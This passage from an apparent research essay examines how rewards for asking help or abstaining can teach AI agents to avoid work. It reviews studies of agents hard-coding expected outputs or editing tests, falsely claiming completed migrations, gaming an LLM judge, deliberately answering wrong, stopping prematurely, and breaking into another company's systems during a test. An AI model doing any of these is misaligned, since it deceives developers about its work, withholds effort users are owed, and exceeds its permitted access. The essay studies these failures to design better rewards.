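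Neither Elish's cases nor the Zurich experiment involved agents trained to ask for help, but the effect of the experiment's payoffs carries over to them. Dictators delegated more when delegation protected them from a penalty, and an agent will learn to ask for approval more often if approval protects its reward. The dictators could anticipate punishment and may have wanted to avoid it, but the agent does not need that motive. A reward can teach it to shift blame even if it has no concept of blame and does not intend to harm the developer.

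Better records could at least show what the developer knew when she decided. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from a company, proposes a permanent log of assignments, drafts, human edits, approvals and the reasons for them. The log also records escalations separately from timeouts and failures. But a signed approval proves only that someone approved. If the log doesn't include the message she saw and the options she had, the approval could make her even easier to blame.

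### What users complain about

There is some evidence on how often users of deployed agents object to these handoffs. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026 and mostly about coding tools or language models. A language model searched them for cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, including these:

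| Complaint | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Handed back or stopped before the task was complete | 301 | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |

Complaints about failing to ask outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one, which is a good reason not to try to reduce avoidance by discouraging questions in general. Besides handoffs, the 4.5% includes postponing work and stopping at an arbitrary point. One example the researchers showed to users was an agent that announced "migration completed" when core features were missing. Detailed messages aren't necessarily reliable either, since 10.3% of the failures were false accounts of what the agent had done.

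These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents hand tasks back. Nobody counted the tasks that went well or the questions that users welcomed. People choose what to post about, and the classifier missed roughly a third of the failures that human annotators found in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users about the failures. Ranking the failures by how many users had experienced them gave an order with almost no correlation (0.03) to the ranking by Reddit complaints. Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the complaints, but 13 of the 16 users asked about it had experienced it.

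Users rated needless questions at 1.9 and early stopping at 2.4 on a five-point scale of seriousness, significantly below the other failures. Low ratings don't necessarily mean users lost little time. In one example of needless asking, based on real posts, the user spent most of a session clicking through confirmations for edits they had already allowed, though no single click was serious.

We also can't tell from the complaints why an agent stopped. A habit learned from being rewarded for asking, an instruction in the product's system prompt and a cautious permission setting could all lead to the same complaint. The researchers excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task, but a user who gets unfinished work back often can't tell whether the agent was unable to finish it or avoided it.

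Usage logs can show how often agents escalate, which complaints can't. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (2026) cites telemetry from Baumann and colleagues in which agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. Its simulation of software teams assigns the higher rate to less capable agents, on the assumption that they need help more often. But an agent trained with a generous reward for asking for help could escalate just as often without being any less capable.

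## Telling avoidance from a justified handoff

An agent with no acceptable way to stop can do more harm than one that stops too easily. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. It reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

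OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. These rewards are ask credits, and they could give agents another way to avoid hard tasks if the graders can't tell a broken task from a hard one.

### Agents that could report a faulty test

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents nine programming problems with defective tests. One problem allows any valid sequence of numbers, but its test accepts only one particular sequence. An agent can solve such a problem correctly and still fail the test, which makes cheating tempting. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent wrote expected outputs into its code or edited the test files.

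Eight models from five companies worked under four conditions. In two of them, the agent had a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer. In two, it had a written policy against cheating, and one condition combined the tool and the policy. Each model tried each problem five times per condition, for a total of 360 runs per condition:

| Condition | Cheated | Solved the problem | Filed a report |
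|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50.6% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 53.6% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 53.1% | – |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 52.5% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, only two of the eight models cheated, both of them Google's Gemini models. A short instruction not to cheat, by itself, lowered the cheating rate only to 16.9%.

The 23.6% baseline is probably high for current models in general, because Gomez left out six models that rarely cheated. It also includes 30 runs in which the agent edited the tests but submitted a correct solution. Excluding these runs, cheating still fell sharply, from 15.3% to 3.6%. Part of the effect may come from the prompts, which told agents that escalating was always preferable to gaming the tests and, in the combined condition, that escalating didn't count as failing to complete the task.

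Gomez also checked whether the agents were using reports to give up. Solve rates didn't fall, although the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro escalated most often, in 24 of its 45 runs with the tool and the policy (53.3%). It solved 24 of the 45 runs, compared with 25 when it had neither. The 24 runs with a report were longer than the others, and in 10 of them it also submitted a correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 escalated nearly as often, and their solve rates didn't fall noticeably either.

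Longer runs are weaker evidence than the solve rates, because a difficult problem can lead to both a long run and a report, whether or not the agent gave up too soon. Gemini's average run fell from 85 messages to 62. It solved about as many problems as before, so it had probably cut mostly wasted effort.

The experiment also made it easy to report a problem and keep working, so a report was not a terminal ask. After a report, the tool sent an automatic receipt saying that no further attempts were needed, but the agent could still submit a solution. The agents had the tool only on defective problems. Gomez also ran nine comparable problems with correct tests, but only without the tool or the policy, so the results don't show how often agents would escalate a sound problem because it was hard.

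Gomez didn't train any of the models or reward them for escalating. The results show how existing models used the option to end a run by reporting a problem, not what they would learn if doing so earned reward. If reporting earned more reward on average than attempting the task, training could teach a model to report tasks that have nothing wrong with them.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

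*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in coding agents. The researchers took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and added faults to the agents' working environment. Six kinds of fault, such as a read-only folder, last until someone outside fixes them. Three kinds stop the agent from testing its work but still let it edit code, and two clear up after one or two failed calls. In the one remaining kind, the reported bug doesn't exist.

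For each lasting fault, the researchers defined the evidence an agent needs before it can reasonably conclude that it needs help. If the source code belongs to the administrator account, for example, the agent must fail to edit it and also either check who owns the file or be refused when it tries to change the permissions. If the connection to the environment fails, the agent must see three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears up after two. An agent hands off prematurely if it stops before it has this evidence, and over-persists if it continues afterwards.

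Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for escalating to a human, for a total of 19,371 runs. These are the results for the six lasting faults:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Saw enough evidence to stop | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Ran until the limit, normally 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
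| Made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents usually had enough evidence to stop after seven or eight steps, with or without the tool, but having the tool changed how they acted on that evidence. The unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords and disabling tests. In the runs with lasting faults, every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

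Even without the tool, agents could end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified and explaining why. Gomez found a similar pattern. Agents could always mention a defect in their submitted answer but did so in only 12% of runs, although their reasoning or code comments raised a concern about the tests in 44%. Agents seem to need a clearly labelled exit and instructions for using it.

The escalation tool led to very few premature handoffs. In ten of the 1,632 runs with the tool and a temporary fault, agents escalated without a repair although the fault would have cleared up. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. On tasks with no fault, the tool changed each model's success rate by less than 4 percentage points, raising it for five models and lowering it for three. Without the tool, the models had solved only 43%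 to 72% of these tasks, so many were hard enough to reveal a strong tendency to avoid work. However, nobody had trained the models on a reward for using this tool.

Some models needed more than a tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B escalated in only 19.7% of runs with lasting faults. Chen and colleagues added a monitor that waited until evidence of a fault had accumulated, then prompted the model to review what work was still possible. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the model's escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the fault and let the agent continue, and the share of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without faults barely changed. These handoffs were useful because the agent got help with the obstacle and then finished the job itself.

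The quality of the messages varied more. Another language model judged that 74% of the escalation tickets for lasting faults gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or tested. A developer who receives one of these incomplete tickets can tell which permission to grant but not what state her files are in.

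### Agentic abstention

Other researchers study the same decision under the name "agentic abstention". An agent can abstain by saying "I don't know", refusing a task, asking for clarification or stopping partway through. Gomez summarizes a study by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) that gave 13 models tasks they couldn't resolve. Most stopped in fewer than half the cases where they should have, and they stopped promptly even less often.

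An agent could do well on a test of only impossible tasks by refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, and the two tasks differ by a single change. For example, an agent has to check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before summarizing it. In the task where it should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

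An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0%. An agent that chooses at random can't average more than 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that completed more tasks weren't reliably better at recognizing when to stop, so improving task performance alone may not be enough to teach them this.

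Some agents stopped only after causing harm. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. They admitted the failure in their final message, but the traveller no longer had a flight. For this reason, Liu and colleagues check the log of the agent's actions as well as its closing message.

### Forcing an attempt

These benchmarks mostly test whether agents stop when they should. To find out whether an agent stops when it shouldn't, a tester can make it attempt the tasks it handed off. The tester restores the files to their state at the handoff, removes the option to ask, and lets the agent continue in an isolated copy of the system. The tester repeats this several times per task to estimate the agent's chance of success, then compares the estimate with the developer's break-even probability.

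A tester needs to estimate the agent's chance of success on each task or kind of task, because an overall average can combine avoided tasks with justified handoffs. Suppose the agent should attempt a task when its chance of success is above 35%, and it succeeds 45% of the time when forced to attempt the tasks it handed off. If its chance is 80% on half of those tasks and 10% on the other half, it avoided the first half and was right to hand off the rest.

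This test can give a very clear result, as it did for Che and colleagues' collapsed language models, which still answered easy questions correctly when forced to respond. The result is harder to interpret for agents. If the payment agent can't see the bank contract, it can guess whether half cents round up and be right perhaps half the time. A correct guess wouldn't show that asking was wrong, since the developer could have settled the question in a minute. The tester therefore has to compare the attempt with the best question the agent could have asked, as well as with a bare handoff.

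A failed attempt isn't conclusive either, because an agent that has learned to hand off hard repairs may have had little practice at finishing them, or may try one quick edit when a careful search would have worked. The tester can give the agent more time, or run a version of the same model from before it was trained with the ask credit. If the older version fixes the bug, the model was capable of the task before that training.

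Chen and colleagues' paired runs come close to this test, since each model attempted the same tasks with and without the escalation tool. But an agent without the tool wasn't forced to continue, because it could still stop early and mark its work as unverified.

### Changing one feature of the task

Forced attempts show whether the agent could have succeeded, but not why it handed off the task. Matched pairs can help identify the cause. Liu and colleagues' pairs vary the reason to stop. A test for avoidance should also vary the difficulty while keeping the available information the same.

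Suppose the payment bug comes in four versions. It is either in one function or spread across five files, and the rounding rule is either in the project's documentation or only in the bank contract, which the agent can't see. Two imaginary agents might hand off these shares of their runs:

| Version of the task | Right move | Agent that asks about missing facts | Agent that avoids hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
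| Easy, rule available | Fix | 5% | 5% |
| Hard, rule available | Fix | 10% | 80% |
| Easy, rule missing | Ask | 90% | 20% |
| Hard, rule missing | Ask | 90% | 85% |

The two agents look almost the same on the hard task with a missing rule, so a benchmark with only such tasks would give both a good score. A tester can tell them apart by supplying the rule but keeping the bug hard, or by keeping the rule hidden but making the bug easy.

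The agent has to be able to fix the hard version often enough to make it worth trying, which the tester can establish by forcing the agent to attempt it. The tester also has to check that making the bug harder hasn't created new gaps in the information the agent needs. For example, a repair that involves five files might raise a real question about which of them the developer wants to change. HiL-Bench's human reviewers made a similar check when they confirmed that agents couldn't find the missing facts elsewhere.

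### Changing the ask credit

An agent may avoid work for reasons other than the reward for asking. For example, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that underconfident language models escalate decisions they could handle.

To test the ask credit itself, a developer can train several copies of an agent that differ only in how much a handoff earns. Suppose there is no penalty for failure, and a handoff is always worth 0.1 to her. Raising the credit from 0.2 to 0.5 should affect some tasks much more than others:

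| Task | Chance of success | Pays better at 0.2 | Pays better at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 80% | Try | Try |
| Hard bug | 40% | Try | Hand off |
| Repair that needs a missing password | 0% | Hand off | Hand off |

If higher credit for handoffs mainly increases handoffs of hard bugs, the agent is responding to the reward rather than to a lack of something it needs. Handoffs for missing passwords should stay about the same. Counting all handoffs together could hide the effect, especially if most of them are justified.

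Even if the handoff rate doesn't change with the size of the credit, the reward could still be causing the handoffs. Zhang and colleagues' language models barely responded to the size of the credit for "I don't know", as long as abstaining earned more than an error. The comparison should therefore include a copy of the agent for which a handoff earns the same as a failure. If the hard-bug handoffs largely disappear only in that copy, even a small credit was enough to produce them.

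Only someone who can retrain the agent can run this test. An outside researcher can state different costs of asking in the prompt, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did. That shows whether the agent adjusts to the stated costs, but a habit learned in training could persist regardless of the prompt.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the payment code fails only when two refunds reach the server at the same moment, and the agent isn't capable of finding the cause. The instructions are complete and the tests are correct. The agent's inability justifies the handoff, but comparing easy and hard bugs would make it look like avoidance, since the agent fixes the easy ones and hands off this one. Forced attempts are the better test here, though they can take many runs. If the agent succeeds once in 20 attempts, its true chance of success could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%, so 20 attempts may be too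 few if the developer's threshold is 10%.

The line between "can't" and "didn't try enough" also depends on how much work the developer wants to pay for. An agent that can fix a bug in six hours but not in one should perhaps stop after an hour and explain what it has ruled out. A task may also be possible even if nobody has solved it yet, and this may be true of some of the 198 security tasks that OpenAI's models failed to solve.

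When an action is easy but its effects are irreversible, a justified request for help can look like avoidance if the agent is judged by its success rate alone. Suppose an agent has to send 3,000 corrected refunds, and it gets this right 98% of the time in a simulated shop. If a mistake would do enough harm, a 98% chance of success is still too low for the agent to act without asking. To check whether the agent is responding to the possible harm, the tester can give it the same job on a test server, where mistakes are harmless. An agent that asks before sending real refunds but not test ones is drawing the right distinction.

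Even then, the agent should pass on no more than it has to. It can calculate the amounts, check them against the orders and ask only for permission to send them. If it also leaves the calculations to the developer, its request for approval is justified, but handing off the calculations is avoidance. The flight agents in Liu and colleagues' tests needed to separate their tasks in the same way because, unlike looking for a new seat, cancelling the old one could cause harm.

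A handoff is most difficult to judge when the task is both hard and broken, because the agent may have stopped for either reason. Gomez's nine problems were of this kind. The original tests couldn't reliably grade a forced attempt because they might reject a correct solution, so Gomez used separate checking programs. These confirmed ten correct solutions from Gemini's escalated runs that the original tests had rejected.

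A tester can repair the broken test without making the problem easier. If the agent then solves the problem, the defect probably caused the earlier handoff. If the agent still hands the problem off but can solve it when forced to try, difficulty was probably the reason. The tester should also give the agent an easy problem with the same defect, because an agent that reports defects should report this one too.

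A precise report is evidence that a handoff was justified, but not proof. In Gomez's experiment, 153 of 154 reports named the real defect, unlike a message such as "How would you like me to proceed?" But an agent could name a real defect and still use it as an excuse to leave a solvable problem unfinished. Another of Gomez's problems shows how a handoff could seem justified only in hindsight. Its defect was in hidden tests that the agent couldn't read, so an agent that handed it off only because it looked hard would have seemed justified once the defect was found. Chen and colleagues' method guards against this by judging an agent on the evidence it had when it stopped.

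### Whether anyone has shown this in a deployed agent

No published study appears to have shown a deployed frontier agent avoiding work because its training rewarded it for asking. GPT-5.6 Terra's premature handoffs are among the closest examples, but there were only nine, they came from an experiment, and nobody has traced them to a reward.

Studies of agents mostly find that they carry on when they should stop, which is the opposite of avoidance. This is partly because researchers chose tasks where stopping was right. A model that avoided hard but sound tasks could do quite well on many of those tasks. To show that a reward for asking caused avoidance in a commercial agent, someone would need to know how its developer scored handoffs in training and then train comparable copies with different scoring. For now, probably only the companies that build these agents can do that.

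## Rewards that pay for needed questions and not for giving up

Developers can choose a better reward without first proving that a deployed agent avoids work. They can make the credit for giving up depend on what the agent is able to do, or reward questions only through their effect on the finished task. They can also check an agent's claims that a task is broken, or have it attempt every task and report how likely it is to be right. Each approach prevents some ways of avoiding work but not others. The evidence is uneven, because researchers have tested the abstention and confidence methods below on models that answer questions, not on agents that work with people.

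### Credit that depends on the agent's ability

A fixed credit for "I don't know" is just as large when the model could have answered as when it couldn't. Gao and colleagues designed KARL to avoid this. It samples eight responses to a question and sets the rewards according to whether any of them is right:

| The group of eight contains | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
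| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | +1 | −1 |

If a model usually knows the answer, abstaining rarely pays, because its other responses show that it knows.

In the first of two training stages, half the questions use the ability-based reward and the other half use a plain one, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the plain reward, a group with only errors and abstentions doesn't push the model towards abstaining, so the model can practise answering before it falls into the abstention trap. In the second stage, every question uses the ability-based reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

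On Natural Questions, both models answered more often than with the fixed three-valued reward:

| Model and reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, +1/0/−1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

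About 60% of Llama's extra answers were right, but only 43% of Qwen's were. If an error is as bad as a right answer is good, KARL helped Llama and hurt Qwen. Gao and colleagues report an improvement for both because their reliability score also falls when a model abstains a lot. KARL is better for Qwen only if an error is less than about three-quarters as bad as a right answer is good.

The staging matters as much as the reward. When the researchers used the ability-based reward from the start, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%, close to the result with fixed rewards. When they used only the plain reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce, and 44.5% of the answers were wrong.

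One reason for the poor result without staging may be that KARL measures ability from attempts. A model that often abstains makes few attempts, so it will look less capable than it is. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing a task. If seven of its eight episodes are attempts, the chance that all seven fail is only 3%. If only one is an attempt, it fails 60% of the time, and all seven handoffs then earn +1. In such groups, training favours trying only when the chance of success is above 50%.

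### Tasks the agent rarely finishes

The rule can also misclassify tasks that are feasible but hard. Suppose the payment agent has a 5% chance of fixing an obscure bug. If it tries eight times, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the rule then classifies the bug as beyond the agent's ability. If one of the eight episodes is a handoff, the other seven attempts all fail 70% of the time. On average, the handoff earns +0.4, while an attempt earns −0.9.

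The developer might still want the agent to try. Suppose the bug would take her four hours to fix, an attempt takes five minutes to review, and a bare question takes two minutes to read. If failed attempts do no damage, trying saves her time whenever the chance of success is above about 1%.

Larger groups reduce this problem but don't remove it. In groups with one handoff, training favours handing off until the chance of success reaches about 33% with groups of four, 22% with groups of eight and 14% with groups of sixteen. The break-even probability therefore depends on group size, a technical setting unrelated to the developer's time. Gao and colleagues found that abstention fell from 56.8% with groups of four to 40.6% with groups of eight, but it didn't fall further with groups of sixteen, so this calculation explains only part of what happened.

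The difficulty of the training questions also matters. After training on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions that the original model got right only about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the standard set.

For agents, lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Suppose the payment agent asks about the hidden rounding rule in one attempt and guesses it in the other seven. If each guess is right half the time, at least one of the seven will succeed in more than 99% of groups, and KARL's rule will give −1 to the attempt that asked. The same would happen to an attempt that asked permission before sending thousands of refunds, if the others sent them without asking and were not penalized. KARL's reward measures whether the agent can produce the right result,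 not whether it should have acted without asking.

Gao and colleagues first used a language model to judge whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention. The trained model learned to exploit this by writing ambiguous responses, which the judge could count as right if they included the correct answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers then searched responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the rest to the judge. A coding agent could do something similar by submitting a doubtful patch with a note asking the developer to check it. Its grader would need a rule for whether that counts as an attempt or a handoff.

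### Adjusting the credit gradually

KARL's credit jumps from +1 to −1 as soon as one response is right, whereas TIAR, a method from Pan and colleagues, uses a gradual adjustment. It calculates the usual advantages from rewards of +1, 0 and −1, then adds 1 − 2*r* to the advantage of each abstention, where *r* is the share of attempts in the group that were right. The adjustment is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Right and wrong answers keep their original advantages, which avoids the coupling problem.

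In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, TIAR's adjustment raises the abstention's advantage from 0.90 to 1.61. With six right answers and one wrong one, it lowers the advantage from −0.90 to −1.61. The adjustment always strengthens the existing push toward or away from abstaining, because the two change direction together when half the attempts are right. TIAR therefore keeps the 50% break-even probability. In a group with seven errors and one abstention, it raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65, so it doesn't remove the early pressure to abstain.

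The measured benefit was small. On a score that combines precision and recall for abstentions, TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were a fair coin toss between the two methods, TIAR would do at least that well more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. The results come from single training runs on single-turn questions, and Pan and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover agents that ask for clarification during a longer conversation.

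### Credit through the finished task

A question can also be rewarded indirectly, as in the reward Sowietzki and colleagues used, which subtracts a penalty for each question from the outcome reward.

Suppose a working patch earns 1, a failed one earns 0 and each question costs 0.1:

| Task and reply | Chance without asking | Chance after the reply | Reward without asking | Reward with one question |
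|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rounding rule; developer states the rule | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Hard bug; developer says "please fix it" | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Hard bug; developer sends a working patch | 40% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The first two rows show what a developer would want. The agent has a reason to ask about the missing rule but gains nothing from asking "How would you like me to proceed?" If it asks and then stops, it earns −0.1.

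In the last row, the agent can again avoid the hard task. It never formally hands the task over, but the developer does the repair and the agent pastes in her patch. With a helper like this, asking earns more expected reward than working alone whenever the agent's own chance of success is below 85%. A training program with a knowledgeable simulated user could create this incentive by accident, since the user may have the solution and loses no time by sharing it.

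One remedy is to restrict the helper to facts that the agent cannot find for itself, as Trinh's group did in HiL-Bench. Another is to base the penalty for asking on the time the helper needs to produce the reply. At 0.02 points per minute, asking for a rounding rule that takes one minute to look up carries a penalty of 0.02 and earns 0.88 on average. Asking for a patch that takes the developer 40 minutes carries a penalty of 0.80 and earns only 0.15, less than the 0.40 for trying. With a simulated user, though, someone has to estimate how long a real person would have needed.

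### When the outcome alone doesn't teach asking

Rewarding the outcome may not teach an agent to ask questions if it rarely asks any. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* tested this with CIGAsk, a method for training language models that answer questions about tables and texts. In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists amounts for both 2018 and 2019, so a good model asks which year the user means.

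CIGAsk adds two rewards to the score for the final answer. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the right answer. The other gives +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and −0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports:

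| Rewards added to the answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Usefulness of the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus for asking when needed | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The model needed the extra rewards to learn to ask questions, but it also questioned many users whose requests were already clear. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. At that rate, about 61% of the conversations in which the fully trained model asked a question began with a clear request.

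The bonus for asking about an ambiguous request doesn't depend on the final answer, but it doesn't reward giving up, because a right answer always adds a full point. Leaving aside the reward for a useful reply, a model that asks about such a request earns 1.3 if its final answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong.

A simulated user's reply that contains the answer would also score well for usefulness, because it makes the right answer much more probable. The reward is capped, but such a reply could still get the model the maximum. The formula therefore relies on the simulated user to supply only the missing information.

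*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards questions without using the right answer. It compares the probability of the agent's next action after the real reply with its probability after a placeholder, "No information found." A question gets more credit if the real reply changes that probability a lot. The method gives this credit less weight when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, because the outcomes then provide a clear signal.

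Their experiments tested agents that planned trips, wrote code or handled customer-service requests with simulated users. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 0.267 to 0.455, compared with 0.410 for the best alternative training method. Without the outcome reward, the score reached only 0.312, so learning to get informative replies helped much less than also learning to finish the task.

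A terminal ask earns no information credit under this method, because no action follows it. But the agent might still learn to ask broad questions that bring long replies. Kong and colleagues found that, of the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic ones. When they stopped adjusting the weight of the information credit, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

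That check catches vague questions but not requests for the solution. A question such as "Which line should I change, and to what?" would pass, because it is targeted and a reply with a complete patch would greatly change the agent's next action.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask questions about incomplete software issues before a coding agent starts the repair. Its reward favours questions about information that helps with the repair and that a user could plausibly provide. The coding agent resolved 36.8% of the issues with CLARITI's questions, about as many as with GPT-5's. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

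CLARITI doesn't write the patch, so it has no repair work of its own to avoid, but it could still ask the user for too much. In the study, guidance on how to implement the fix, including which functions to change, had the second-strongest association with success, after error messages. Asking which function to change is sensible if the user already knows, but a reward based on success encourages the question even if she would have to spend an hour finding out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues limit this problem by counting a question as answerable only if the original issue contains the information it asks for.

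### Checking claims that a task is broken

OpenAI's plan to reward agents for identifying broken tasks needs a way to keep them from calling every hard task broken.

A developer can mix tasks that she has deliberately broken with sound ones, so that she knows which reports are true. Suppose a finished task or a correct report earns 1, a false report costs 0.5, and an honest failure earns 0. If *b* is the chance that the task is broken, a report earns on average

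*b* − 0.5(1 − *b*) = 1.5*b* − 0.5.

An agent with no hope of finishing therefore gains by reporting only if the task is at least one-third likely to be broken. An agent with some hope should need stronger evidence, because a report gives up its chance of finishing. If its chance of finishing a sound task is *p*, trying earns (1 − *b*)*p* on average, so reporting pays better when *b* is above (0.5 + *p*)/(1.5 + *p*):

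| Chance of finishing if the task is sound | Reporting pays when the chance of a defect is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 80% | 57% |

The mix of tasks can undermine this. Suppose 20% of the tasks are broken and the agent can't finish 30% of the sound ones. For every 100 tasks, it will be stuck on 20 broken and 24 sound ones. A task it is stuck on then has a 45% chance of being broken, so reporting every such task earns 0.18 on average, even if the agent never looks for the cause.

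The developer could raise the penalty for a false report above 0.83, which would remove the gain from this strategy. She could also require the agent to name the defect. If an agent that hasn't investigated names the right defect in one of every ten broken tasks, reporting everything it is stuck on loses about 0.43 points on average, even with the original penalty. A precise report also saves her time because she can go straight to the faulty test.

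Somebody has to check the agent's reports on tasks that the developer didn't break herself. If she checks one in ten and gives full credit to the rest, a false report earns 0.85 points on average. To bring that average below zero, she would need to deduct more than 9 points for each false report she catches. Giving unchecked reports no credit is safer, but it gives the agent less incentive to report real defects.

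### When an honest report costs more than cheating

A strong objection to penalizing false reports is that an agent may work carefully, suspect a defect and still be wrong. If the penalty makes honest reporting too risky, the agent may earn more reward by faking success, which is the problem that reports were meant to solve.

Suppose an agent is stuck and thinks there is a 20% chance that the test is broken. A report earns −0.20 on average. The agent could instead write the expected output into the code, which earns 1 if the grader misses the trick and −1 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches 55% of such tricks, cheating earns −0.10 on average, which is still a loss but a smaller one than the report's.

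One reply is to let the agent say "I couldn't fix this, and I don't know why" for a reward of 0, which is more than it would get for either the report or the trick. If failed attempts also earn 0 and computing time doesn't affect the reward, trying still has a higher expected reward than giving up whenever it has any chance of success.

But if admitting failure earns nothing, an agent still does better by cheating when cheating usually works. If the grader catches only 40% of cheating, cheating earns 0.20 on average. To make cheating worse than admitting failure, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 1.5, or 9 if the grader catches only one case in ten. The developer could instead give 0.3 for admitting failure, but that is another ask credit, and an agent would give up on tasks with up to a 30% chance of success. Better detection discourages cheating without rewarding the agent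 for giving up.

She could also waive the penalty when a mistaken report includes evidence she can reproduce, such as a test that seems to contradict the written instructions. This protects careful agents but gives others a reason to produce convincing evidence for weak claims. Someone also has to spend time judging the evidence.

Gomez's results are somewhat encouraging because a reporting tool and a policy against cheating reduced cheating. But it is still unclear how agents would behave after thousands of episodes in which both true and false reports affected their reward.

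### Attempting every task and reporting confidence

An agent can't avoid hard tasks by asking for help if training doesn't give it that option. In the method that Che and colleagues recommend, a model attempts every question and reports its estimated probability of being correct. Developers decide only after training which answers to use and which to withhold or pass to a person.

The reward for the report has to make honesty pay. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the model gets its highest average score only by reporting its true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, which Che and colleagues write as

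1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *c* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average score depends on what it reports, shown here beside a simpler rule that subtracts the error without squaring it:

| Reported confidence | Average Brier score | Average score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
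| 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the Brier score, the honest report of 70% does best. The simpler rule rewards the model for claiming to be certain.

This design avoids abstention collapse because the model answers every question, so it keeps getting feedback. If it reports 10% confidence when its true chance of being right is 90%, the feedback pushes its estimate up strongly every time. In simulations with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers and a strong internal signal of confidence, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. The model with confidence reports answered 44.2%, and the model trained to abstain answered none.

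### Why being correct must earn more than honest reporting

Using the Brier score as the only reward creates a new way to give up. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.79 if it honestly reports 30%. If it gives a wrong answer on purpose and reports 0%, it earns a perfect 1. Training would reward the model for getting worse at hard questions, as long as it honestly reported its low chance of being right.

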